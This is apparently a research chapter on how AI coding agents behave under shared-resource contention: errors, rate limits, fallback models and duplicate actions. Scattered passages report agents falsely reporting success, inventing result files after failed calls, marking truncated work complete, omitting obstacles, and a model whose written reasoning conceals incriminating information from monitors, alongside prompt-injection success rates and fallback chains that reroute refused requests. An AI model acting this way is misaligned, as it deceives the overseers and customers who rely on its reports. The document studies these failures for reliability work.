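A shortage of processor time rarely ends a command, but it can change what the agent learns from the command. Suppose agent B is trying to make a program faster. It times the program at 10 seconds, improves it, and times it again while agent A is compiling code on the same server. The second run takes 12 seconds, although it would have taken 8 if the server had been idle. B may then discard a good change without seeing any error message.

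Li and colleagues measured this effect on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms. They scored the same finished programs under different conditions, so only the measurements could differ. When the machine admitted agents without controlling their individual commands, scores averaged 77 percent higher than on reserved hardware, with a standard deviation of 278 percent over 32 tasks. Errors went in both directions, probably because the score compares two timings and contention can slow either one. A second run on reserved hardware differed from the first by only 1 percent on average, so ordinary variation can't explain the errors. Li and colleagues did not test how a live agent would have acted on the false scores.

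TideSand reduced the average error to −4 percent by delaying commands before they start. It holds back the model's reply until the command's predicted processor use, added to what other commands are using, fits within 70 percent of the machine's capacity. To the agent, this looks like a slow model. Once the command starts, it usually has the processor time it needs, so its timing is close to what it would be on an idle machine. Across three benchmarks and two models, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservation, with similarly accurate timings.

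## How agents respond to errors, delays and cut-off output

When quota, memory or processor time runs short, an agent receives an error, a late reply or an incomplete one. Unless the software around the model handles the problem, the model chooses the next action, and its choice affects both the agent's task and the load on other agents.

### Seven responses

Suppose one of the ten coding agents looks up a library in a search tool and gets the reply "too many requests". It can respond in seven ways:

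| Response | Effect on the shared load | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then try again | Falls during the wait | Finishes later, unless a time limit runs out first |
| Repeat the call at once | Rises | Succeeds if the shortage was very brief, but may carry out an action twice |
| Change tool | Moves to another service | Continues, perhaps with poorer information |
| Change plan | Rises by at least one model call | Continues, perhaps without the step that failed |
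| Ask a person for help | Falls until the person answers | Pauses |
| Stop and report the failure | Falls | Stays unfinished, but the team knows |
| Report success without doing the work | Falls | Stays unfinished, and the team doesn't know |

An agent that falsely reports success reduces the load on the shared resource as much as one that stops and reports that it failed. A team that watches only its usage and error charts would therefore think the fleet was recovering.

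Whether an agent waits depends mostly on the software, because a model can wait only if it has a way to do so, such as a command that pauses for a set time. Switching tools can move a shortage instead of ending it. If all ten agents switch from one search tool to another in the same minute, the second tool may start rejecting calls too.

### What fault injection measures

Researchers study these responses by fault injection. They make some calls fail, finish late or return damaged results, then compare the agent's behaviour with a normal run. Because the researchers set the fault rate in each study below, the results show how agents respond to faults but not how often other agents cause them.

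The failure coupling defined earlier, $\Delta_B$, depends on both. If agent A affects agent B only by making a fault more likely, then

$$\Delta_B = \big[P(\text{fault} \mid \text{A running}) - P(\text{fault} \mid \text{B alone})\big] \times \big[P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{fault}) - P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{no fault})\big]$$

Fault injection estimates how much a fault raises an agent's failure rate, but not how much other agents' load raises its chance of meeting a fault. Coupling is the product of the two. If agent A's load raises agent B's chance of meeting a fault from 5 to 25 percent, and a fault raises B's failure rate by 10 percentage points, then A's load raises B's failure rate by 2 percentage points (0.20 × 10). An agent that handles faults badly may therefore be little affected by its neighbours if they rarely cause faults.

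### Rate limits and failing tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared rate limits with other faults. Agents based on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, carried out tasks such as booking flights and closing support tickets. In one test with 80 runs for each type of fault, the agents completed 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits.

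Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and reports that they led agents to abandon tasks instead of retrying. The ranking is based on very few failures. If rate limits and timeouts were equally harmful, a gap of four runs or more would still occur by chance about one time in five. Gupta also found that agents that wrote a reflection after each failure recovered from 35 of 52 faults, while simpler agents recovered from 38 of 47. These numbers are also small, but they don't support the idea that more thinking after an error helps.

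*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults: Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected problem reports from 1,774 public projects that offer such tools and injected faults in the same proportions as in those reports. They ran 25 tasks with three kinds of agent software and an open OpenAI model in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Of the 1,350 runs, 450 included faults.

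Faults reduced the average task score, as judged by another model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the 450 runs, 420 still finished, so most of the damage was to the quality of the answers. After a failed call, the agents called a different tool 57 percent of the time, tried the same one again 21 percent of the time, and otherwise answered without calling any more tools. Agents changed tools much more often, after 68 percent of failures, when their software drew up a new list of tool calls in each round. With each of the other two kinds of software, agents changed tools after 33 percent of failures, and they stopped calling tools after 44 and 49 percent.

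In the paper, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one when faults occurred. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, and both models belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for other models.

In 38 of the 450 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and one did so 12 times. Zou and colleagues warned about this kind of repetition but did not measure it. Iannillo and colleagues also read the larger model's reasoning in one kind of software. In the cases they examined, the reasoning never established whether a fault was permanent or temporary.

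The distinction between permanent and temporary faults matters for contention because most shortages end. About 91 percent of the fault mix was permanent, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. Changing tools makes sense when a tool is broken for good, but waiting may be better when a quota refills within a minute. The fall in scores therefore gives little idea of how well these agents would cope with a short overload.

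### How the wording and placement of an error change the response

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters respond to errors, including temporary ones. The tools in the main experiments only read data, so the correct response to a temporary error was to repeat the call. In the first experiment, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of those five never did. When the researchers deleted the failed call and instead described the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always repeated the call.

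However, with the failed call deleted, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and told the user about an error that could not be fixed only 2 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent normally. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new user message raised this to 100 percent. This version also raised success after explicit errors on ToolMaze, a public benchmark with failing tools, by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but a second benchmark showed no measurable gain.

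The note might need to change for a fleet of agents. For temporary errors, it reads "retrying the same call is expected to succeed" and gives no waiting time. A single agent that is only reading data can follow this advice safely, but ten agents rejected in the same second would all retry at once. Woo and colleagues tested agents one at a time, so this problem could not arise in their tests.

More specific errors also help when agents try to change the same data. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested agents after the system had blocked a change because the data had changed in the meantime, making it unsafe to resend the blocked change. When agents learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy, they still tried again after 48.2 percent of blocks. When the message named the condition that had failed and gave the current value, they tried again after 1.6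 percent.

Some agents respond to an error by inventing a result. In a test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write it to a file and run tests. When the service refused access, the agent still wrote a result file, with contents it must have invented, in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. With the added note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The samples are tiny and the error was a refusal rather than a shortage, but the test shows that a normal-looking file can hide a failed call.

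Agents also skip tools when nothing has gone wrong. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from tools in 27 runs with faults and in 21 runs in the matching set without faults. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A team that finds unsupported answers in an overloaded fleet should therefore check how common they are under light load.

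All these experiments disturbed the agents' tools. Shared quotas and model servers affect the model's own replies, where faults may do more harm. Woo and colleagues cite AgentChaos, a study in which faults injected into those replies lowered first-attempt success by up to 50 percentage points.

### A payment whose reply was lost

Repeating a call that only reads data costs little. A repeated payment is different. Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $40. It calls a billing service, the service charges the card, and the reply is lost on the way back. After 30 seconds, the agent's software reports a timeout. Three different histories would look the same to the agent:

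- The request never arrived. The customer has paid nothing, and the agent should send it again.
- The charge went through and only the reply was lost. If the agent sends the request again, the customer pays $80.
- The request is still in the service's queue. The customer has paid nothing yet, but will pay $80 if the agent sends the request again.

The agent can check the service's list of recent charges. If the $40 charge is there, as it is in this example, the request went through. If it is missing, the request may never have arrived or may still be in the queue, and in the second case a new request would lead to two charges.

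Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose the agent follows a rule that always completes the payment within a time $T$ when the original request has been lost. To do so, it must send the request again within that time. Now suppose the original was not lost but delayed by $\delta$, and that new charges take up to $\lambda$ to appear in the list. If

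$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

the agent sees exactly the same things up to the moment it resends, so it resends in this case too and the customer pays twice. A careful agent can avoid the problem by waiting only if it knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

An idempotency key lets an agent resend a request until it gets a reply, without the service carrying it out twice. The key is a unique string that the agent attaches to the first request and every repeat. The service carries out the request at most once per key and answers later copies with the original result.

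Li measured how often agents repeat actions in a simulated environment with billing, email, support tickets and other services. The study covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs. The table shows how often six frontier models carried out an action twice, even though the instructions told them to do everything exactly once:

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
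| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It was still in progress when the timeout came | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strongest models handle a lost payment reply well because they check whether the payment went through before resending it. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 percent of such cases. From the start, billing was one of the few services that accepted a key to prevent duplicates, so most duplicates came from actions without that protection, such as emails and software deployments.

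Of these faults, the one with the 56 percent duplicate rate is the most likely to result from contention. An overloaded service may hold a request in its queue until the agent's software times out, and then carry it out. Rejecting the request immediately is much safer, because the error shows that the action did not happen. Explicit errors, including rate limits, led to duplicates in only 0.4 percent of runs. This suggests that a busy service should reject payments and similar requests early if it can't finish them before the agent's software times out, although queueing works well for calls that only read data.

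Waiting before resending a request did not reliably prevent duplicate actions. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request duplicated the action, because the original took 90 seconds to complete. In another test, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84 percent of runs right and took an average of 50 minutes per run. When every service accepted keys and the software attached them automatically, 94 percent of runs were right and the average was 1.5 minutes.

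Agents usually use idempotency keys when a service accepts them. When all services accepted them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key, and a few from agents that made a new key for the retry. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents retried with the original key led to a duplicate.

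A key's label can lead a model to choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time.

In a fleet, a retry can also lose its original key when a different agent takes over the task. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that checks the result of an action before repeating it. The software reduced duplicates in 300 runs with one model and two tasks, but it computes each key partly from the agent's identity. If one agent crashes after sending a payment and another takes over, the second agent would produce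 a different key, and the service would treat its request as a new payment. A key based on the task instead of the agent would avoid this.

Automatic retries suit model calls but can do harm when a request carries out an action. In Li's tests, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent when client software silently retried failed requests. The software repeated the action before the model could check whether the first request had worked.

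Asking a simulated operator for help prevented many duplicate actions. When a service gave agents no way to check what had happened, they asked the operator in 87 percent of cases and duplicated 13 percent of actions. When they could check, they relied on that and duplicated about 30 percent. The operator always answered truthfully after 15 simulated minutes, which may be optimistic for a team with ten agents asking at once.

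Agents rarely report their duplicates. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs had at least one duplicate, and in 90 percent of them the agent described the task as completed in its final report. Unlike agents that invent a result, these agents did the work, and they probably had no sign that it had happened twice, so the customer may be the first to notice.

An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but the agent can't use it to determine whether the first one succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this with recorded model outputs and deliberately lost or delayed replies. Simple software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. Software with keys and a stored record of actions repeated none, but it left the outcome unknown in all 100 trials of the Linux test until the researchers also enabled a step that checked the outcome with the service. The complete system ran at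 about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one, so a team might reserve it for actions that are harmful to repeat.

### One second of delay

A delay need not cause a timeout to slow a whole workflow. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, added one second to a single model call in the planning stage and measured the amplification:

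$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{extra time for the whole task}}{\text{injected delay}}$$

Each condition covered 30 programming tasks, each run five times. In a simple workflow, where one agent plans and another writes the code, the average amplification was 1.053, so one second of delay added about one second. In ChatDev, a system of several agents that design, write and test software through conversation, the average was 48.1. Delaying a message between agents by one second gave average amplifications of 1.295 in the simple workflow and 59.2 in ChatDev.

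Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the ChatDev figures to effects that spread through many later calls. This explanation is hard to accept without more evidence. A one-second pause doesn't change the text the models receive, so it should add about one second unless something times out or agents act in a different order. The runs also vary by chance, and one conversation may take many more turns than another. If task times had a standard deviation of five minutes, the difference in mean time between two sets of 150 runs would have a standard error of about 35 seconds, even without an injected delay.

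The medians were 13.9 for the delayed model call and 6.6 for the delayed message, far below the averages, which also suggests that a few long runs account for much of the effect. Injecting a longer delay would be a useful test. A ten-second delay should add about eight minutes if the true amplification is 48, or about ten seconds if the result came from random variation.

### Failures that raise no error

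Software can detect that a reply is late or missing, but it may have no sign that a reply is incomplete. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 29,000 runs of systems whose agents message one another. They delayed, dropped or altered messages in 100 tasks, including web browsing and software repair. The faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 percent of those runs failed.

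For 8,335 of the failures, the records were complete enough to show whether the system had noticed a problem when the fault occurred. It had not in 20.7 percent of them. The share depended on the fault:

| Fault | Failures with no immediate warning |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work not delivered | 2.3% |
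| Evidence for the final answer not delivered | 0% |
| Message past its deadline | 0% |

In one run, a message lacked three required pieces of evidence but was in a valid format, and the agent that was supposed to check it accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because the evidence was missing. The failure rates therefore include some runs where a user would have received the right answer.

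Agents could often recover from a lost message if they had another chance to get the information. Zhou and colleagues removed one result from some website administration tasks in which an agent repeatedly fetched tables. The agents later received another table in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

In one study, sending evidence to the final agent by a second, direct route raised success under faults from about 3 to 53 percent. That route carried a copy made before the fault, so the gain would be smaller if both copies travelled through the same overloaded proxy. The study injected faults into messages between agents, but shared machines and networks can also delay or cut short the results that separate agents get from their tools.

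Other results also suggest that agents handle failed calls better than bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five combinations of models and agent software. On average, they passed about nine in ten tests with faults in running a tool, but fewer than half of those with faults in the data it returned. An overloaded service that returns partial results may therefore be worse for agents than one that returns an error.

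A clear warning that output was cut off doesn't always lead an agent to read the rest. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a run in which an agent opened an input file with a tool that returned at most 50 kilobytes and added a notice that it had cut the output. The agent wrote a file with only 49 answers and marked the task complete. It had used about 1 percent of its budget of 5 million tokens, leaving plenty to read the rest of the file.

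### How limits cut work short

Teams set limits on agents to control cost and stop endless loops. Four kinds are common, and contention can affect all of them:

| Limit | What it counts | How other agents' load can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Tokens in one reply | The team may lower it to save shared quota |
| Step limit | Actions or model calls in a task | Failed and repeated calls may use up steps |
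| Time limit | Time for one call or a whole task | Time spent waiting counts |
| Token budget | Tokens used over a whole task | Errors lead to extra calls, and several agents may share the budget |

A reply that reaches its output limit ends there. The provider usually returns the success code, 200, and gives the reason the reply ended in a separate field. Software that checks only the status code treats the fragment as a complete answer. With models that reason before they answer, the reasoning may also count toward the limit, which can leave little or no room for the visible answer.

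The harm depends on where the reply stops. A cut in the middle of a tool call usually raises an error because the software can't read the incomplete text, but a cut between two lines of a plan is harder to notice. For example, if a model's eight-step plan is cut off right after step 5, the agent may carry out those five steps and report that it has finished the plan, without running the tests in step 7 or deleting a temporary password in step 8.

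Some providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, base a call's quota use on the maximum output it allows, which gives teams a reason to set that maximum low. If they set it too low, calls that would have been rejected instead return cut-off replies, which are harder to detect than rejections.

Token budgets differ in which tokens they count. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a budget that counts only the tokens the model generates, and tells the agent after each step how many remain. *BAGEN* (2026) also counts input tokens and asks the model partway through whether it can still finish. Since each call repeats the agent's history, a budget that includes input runs out faster as the task goes on. Step limits also vary in what they count, and *R^3-Bench* (2026) counts actions that do computation but not routine file operations.

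### Agents under tight budgets

Some agents work the same way whatever their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave a standard agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of either 30 or 100 tool calls. The agent averaged 13.77 searches with the smaller budget and 14.24 with the larger, and its accuracy barely changed. The budget rarely mattered because the agent usually stopped when it found a plausible answer.

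Other agents use up their steps repeating themselves. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks that took people about ten steps on average and never more than 18. Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit in 0.5 percent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2 percent. Doubling the limit raised the Gemini model's success rate from 3 to 13 percent, but the model still reached the new limit in 44.1 percent of cases. It used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands.

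Long histories can cause similar loops. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated invalid tool calls on coding tasks once its context had grown too long. Removing useless text from the history reduced the number of runs that reached a 100-step limit from 66 to 26. An agent that runs out of steps may therefore have been stuck in a loop caused by its own long history, so a team should check the agent's steps before blaming a shared resource.

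Some runs lose useful work when they are cut off. *Agent in a Bottle* repeated 21 runs without the 5-million-token limit that had stopped them, and some produced much better results. But the limit did not explain most of the poor results in the study, since many agents did badly with tokens left.

Contention affects time limits most directly, because every delay uses up time even if the agent takes no extra steps. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 20 runs of the larger model with faults did not finish, and 18 of these ran out of time at the 50-minute limit. The faults included long delays and calls that never returned.

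### Whether testing and clean-up are lost first

A limit ends a task wherever the agent happens to be, so the steps left for last are most at risk. Suppose a task has 18 steps that the agent must complete in order, with the final tests at step 17 and clean-up at step 18. The limit is 20 attempts. Without errors, the agent always finishes. If each attempt fails with probability 0.2 and the agent has to repeat it, the probability that it completes step $m$ is

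$$P(m) = \sum_{j=m}^{20} \binom{20}{j}\,(0.8)^j\,(0.2)^{20-j}$$

The agent almost always completes step 10, but it completes the final tests only about 41 percent of the time and the clean-up about 21 percent. With a moderate error rate, the agent can therefore finish most of the work but miss the steps that would have revealed a mistake or deleted a temporary password.

None of these studies recorded which steps the agents lost, so the claim that late steps go first is an inference from how limits work. It also assumes that agents leave steps such as testing and clean-up until the end, but many test their work as they go. In the coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded, most agents ran test commands several times in a row, so a limit would probably remove only the last round of tests. Clean-up is more likely to be lost, because an agent can't delete temporary files or accounts while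 it still needs them.

An agent that knows how many steps remain could reserve some for tests and clean-up. This is harder when several agents share a budget. One agent may see that 50,000 tokens are left and plan its last three steps, but another agent may use those tokens before the second step begins.

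## Falling back to a weaker model

When a model is overloaded, the software around an agent can send the call to a different model, usually a cheaper or older one. This keeps the agent working, but a different model now chooses its actions, and the second model's servers take on the extra load.

### How a fallback chain works

A fallback chain is a list of models that the software tries in order. OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes one in detail. Suppose one of the ten coding agents runs on OpenClaw and its model call fails:

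1. OpenClaw checks the type of error. Rate limits, overloaded servers, timeouts and failed logins can all lead to a switch. An overlong prompt does not, because the remedy is to shorten the conversation.
2. If the team has another key or login for the same provider, OpenClaw tries that. After a rate limit or overload, it tries only one by default.
3. If that also fails, OpenClaw records the next model in the chain as the session's model and then sends it the call. Without this record, another part of the program could switch the session back before the new attempt starts.
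4. The user gets a notice that names both models and the reason for the switch.
5. Later calls go straight to the new model. OpenClaw tests the original one every five minutes and returns to it, with another notice, once it has recovered.
6. If every model fails, OpenClaw reports an error that lists each attempt.

OpenClaw doesn't replace a model that the user has explicitly chosen for the session. It reports the failure instead.

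Other products follow different rules. In Claude Code, a fallback chain can hold up to three models, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes calls on to many providers, first tries other companies that host the same model and moves to a different model only if they all fail.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when a server is overloaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
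| Switches after a rate limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tries the original model again | At the user's next message | Every five minutes | At the next request |
| How the user or log can tell | A notice at the switch | A notice at the switch and at the return | The model's name in each reply |

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls between two messages from its user, so under Claude Code's rule, the weaker model may do most of the work in a long task if the switch comes early.

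Fallback can also multiply retries. Agno, a framework for building agents, uses up each model's retries before calling the next model, according to Agno's *Fallback Models*. With three retries per model and three models in the chain, one request can lead to 12 attempts. If they all fail, Agno returns the original model's error, so a log that keeps only the final error doesn't show that the other two models also failed.

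### What the new model receives

The software can send the same conversation to another model, but that model can't reuse the KV cache, because each model computes its own intermediate results. The new model therefore has to process the entire history.

This can use up a quota quickly. A typical coding-agent call in Zhu and colleagues' data relied on about 119,000 cached tokens. If ten such agents switch models in the same minute, their first calls send about 1.2 million uncached tokens. That is more than twice a limit of 500,000 a minute, even if the agents would stay far below the limit once the new model had cached their histories. Returning to the original model may cause the same surge in uncached tokens if its cache has expired. A chain that switches back and forth repeats the surge, which is a reason to stay with the new model for a while, as OpenClaw does.

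The history may also be too long for the new model. When Claude Code summarises a long conversation, it doesn't fall back to a model with a smaller context window, because part of the conversation would be lost before the summary began. If every model in the fallback chain has a smaller window, it shows the original error instead.

### How fallback moves an overload

Suppose two models have separate pools of capacity, and each pool can serve 50 calls a minute. Agents send 80 calls a minute to the first pool and 30 to the second. Without fallback, the first pool rejects 30 calls and the second rejects none. With fallback, those 30 calls go to the second pool, which now receives 60 and has to reject 10. If the rejections fall evenly on old and new callers, the result is:

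| Calls per minute | Without fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Served by the first pool | 50 | 50 |
| Served by the second pool | 30 | 50 |
| Unserved, from the first pool's agents | 30 | 5 |
| Unserved, from the second pool's agents | 0 | 5 |

Fallback reduces total unserved calls from 30 to 10, so it is useful overall. But agents that never used the first pool now have calls rejected because of that pool's load. This couples failures between agents that have separate quotas and may use separate providers.

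If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the demands and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the capacities, an overload of the first pool spreads to the second when

$$D_1 - C_1 > C_2 - D_2$$

In the example, 30 calls spill over, but the second pool has room for only 20. If the first pool's demand were 70 instead of 80, the second pool could take all the extra calls.

Retries make the spill worse. If every caller of the second pool retries up to three times and rejections take no work, the pool receives about 140 attempts a minute instead of 60. If each failed attempt takes half as much work as a successful one, as in the earlier example of a self-sustaining overload, the second pool may stay overloaded even after the first pool recovers and the spill stops. By then almost every attempt fails, so the second pool's own 30 calls a minute lead to about 120 attempts, which take as much work as 60 successful calls.

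Claude Code prevents some of this by not switching models after a rate limit. An agent that exceeds its quota waits or fails instead of sending the excess requests to another model, but it may sit idle while another model has plenty of spare capacity. Switching may not help if the two models share a limit, as several versions of Claude Opus do.

Agents can also return to the original model all at once. If OpenClaw sessions switch away from a model at the same moment, their five-minute tests may coincide too. The sessions then all find the model available and go back to it, which may overload it again. Adding a random delay to the five minutes would spread the tests out, as jitter does for retries.

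### Continuing another model's conversation

After a switch, the new model has to work from text that a different model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, and another write the last turn. It tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, instructions such as required words or a maximum length accumulate over three turns, and the final reply counts as a success only if it satisfies all of them.

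If $S_{A \to B}$ is the average score when model $A$ begins and model $B$ finishes, the study's measure is

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = S_{A \to B} - S_{B \to B}$$

This compares $B$ finishing $A$'s conversation with $B$ finishing its own, so it isolates the effect of the inherited text. It leaves out the gap in ability between the two models. A user whose agent falls back from $A$ to $B$ experiences both:

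$$S_{A \to B} - S_{A \to A} = \Delta_{A \to B} + (S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to A})$$

For example, on CoQA, which is scored out of 100, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.6 on its own and GPT-5-nano scored 68.9. When GPT-5-nano finished conversations that Gemini had started, it scored 73.1. The inherited text raised its score by 4.2 points, but the result was still 5.5 points below Gemini's score without the switch.

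On Multi-IF, the effect of inherited text ranged from −8 to +13 percentage points. It was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 pairings of different models, and 16 of those 18 effects were improvements. On CoQA, 16 of the 72 pairings showed a significant effect, with nine improvements and seven losses. Chance alone would produce about four significant effects on each benchmark.

These 34 findings are not independent. On Multi-IF, 13 of the 18 come from switches to two models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every switch to a given model is compared with the same baseline, which is that model's performance when it writes whole conversations itself. If GPT-5-nano happened to do badly on its baseline, every switch to it would look helpful.

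Still, an improvement makes sense when a weak model takes over from a strong one, because the weak model continues from better text than it would have written and can follow the pattern. GPT-5-nano's success on Multi-IF rose by 10.6 points when it took over from GPT-5.2. Switching back to the strong model is a handoff in the other direction, and GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 points lower when it finished GPT-5-nano's conversations, although that difference could be chance.

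Inherited mistakes can persist even when the new model could check them. In CoQA, the passage remains in the conversation, but Khraishi and colleagues conclude that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. A coding agent might also accept an earlier statement that the tests passed without rerunning them.

The study didn't cover safety or long agent tasks. It tested only a single turn after each switch, so it can't show whether a small effect fades or grows over the hundreds of steps an agent may take. Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying old conversations through a fallback model before relying on it. A team would need to use conversations from its own kind of work, because a model's sensitivity to inherited text on one benchmark correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with its sensitivity on the other.

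### Whether the fallback model is less safe

A weaker model may also be easier to mislead or more likely to take unauthorised actions. Developers publish test results for both risks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

One common test uses indirect prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in a web page, file or tool result that the agent will read. The table shows the share of these attacks that succeeded against two generations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI used the name Sol for its flagship in one generation and for a cheaper model in the next.

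| Model | Place in its generation | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Lower-cost | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Fastest and most cost-efficient | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Cheaper | 2.87% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the GPT-5.6 results, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes those three models. The other two figures follow from the defence rates of 99.79 percent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and 97.13 percent in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

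In the GPT-5.6 family, the cheapest model resisted these attacks best. In the next generation, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. That ratio is rough because the figures come from different months and OpenAI revises its tests. An automated attacker wrote the attacks, so the rates don't measure how often agents follow malicious instructions in ordinary use.

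Even occasional fallback can matter with a gap this large. If a fleet sends a fifth of its calls to GPT-6 Sol and the rest to GPT-6 Astra, and attacks are spread evenly, the average success rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.21\% + 0.2 \times 2.87\% \approx 0.74\%$$

This is about three and a half times the rate with Astra alone, and more than three quarters of the successful attacks would come through the calls that fell back.

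OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Agents in a fleet short of resources run into many such obstacles, whichever of the two models they use.

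Falling back to an older model can be riskier than falling back to a cheaper one. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier flagship, received about twice as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-6 Astra. Sol's reasoning may be easier to monitor, though, because Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

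Anthropic's models show a similarly mixed pattern. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. Claude Opus 5 scored better than Sonnet 5 on an automated audit of the models' behaviour, but Anthropic reports that it also scored better than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 costs half as much as Claude Fable 5, another of the company's strongest models. A team that wants a cheaper fallback therefore has to compare specific models rather than rely on price alone.

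The team also has to repeat the comparison as new models come out. Anthropic's example of a saved fallback chain lists Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by their exact names, although version 5.5 of each is now available. Such a chain keeps using the older models until someone edits it. Claude Code also accepts general names such as "sonnet", which normally move to newer versions automatically, but then the fallback model can change before the team has tested the new one.

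A fallback chain can also weaken safety if it treats a refusal as a fault. By default, OpenRouter tries the next model when moderation blocks a request, just as it does after a rate limit. A team that added the chain to handle overloads may therefore also be sending blocked requests to another model. OpenClaw's chain does not pass on requests that Claude Fable 5 refuses for safety reasons, although Anthropic's servers can send them to an older model if the user calls Anthropic's API directly.

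### Downgrades without notice

Some software switches models without notice. YourGPT's *Fallback*, the documentation for a developer kit, describes a feature that "silently tries the next model" after a rate limit, server error or timeout. Developers don't have to change their code, but the team may have no reason to suspect a switch when the agent's work gets worse. The team's error charts may even improve during an overload, because calls that would have failed now succeed on a weaker model.

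A formal notice may not reach anyone either. OpenClaw announces a switch only once, so anyone who joins the conversation later has to check the session's status. OpenRouter puts the model's name in every reply, but this helps only if the agent's software saves it. Claude Code doesn't show the configured fallback chain in its status display, so users may first learn of the chain from the notice of a switch.

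Claude Code can also replace a model that an organisation's rules forbid. In interactive sessions, it warns the user when this happens to a subagent, an agent that the main one starts for part of a task. It does not warn the user when this happens to a teammate, a separate agent working in the same team. Load does not cause this substitution, but anyone comparing the agents' results could mistake its effect for an effect of contention.

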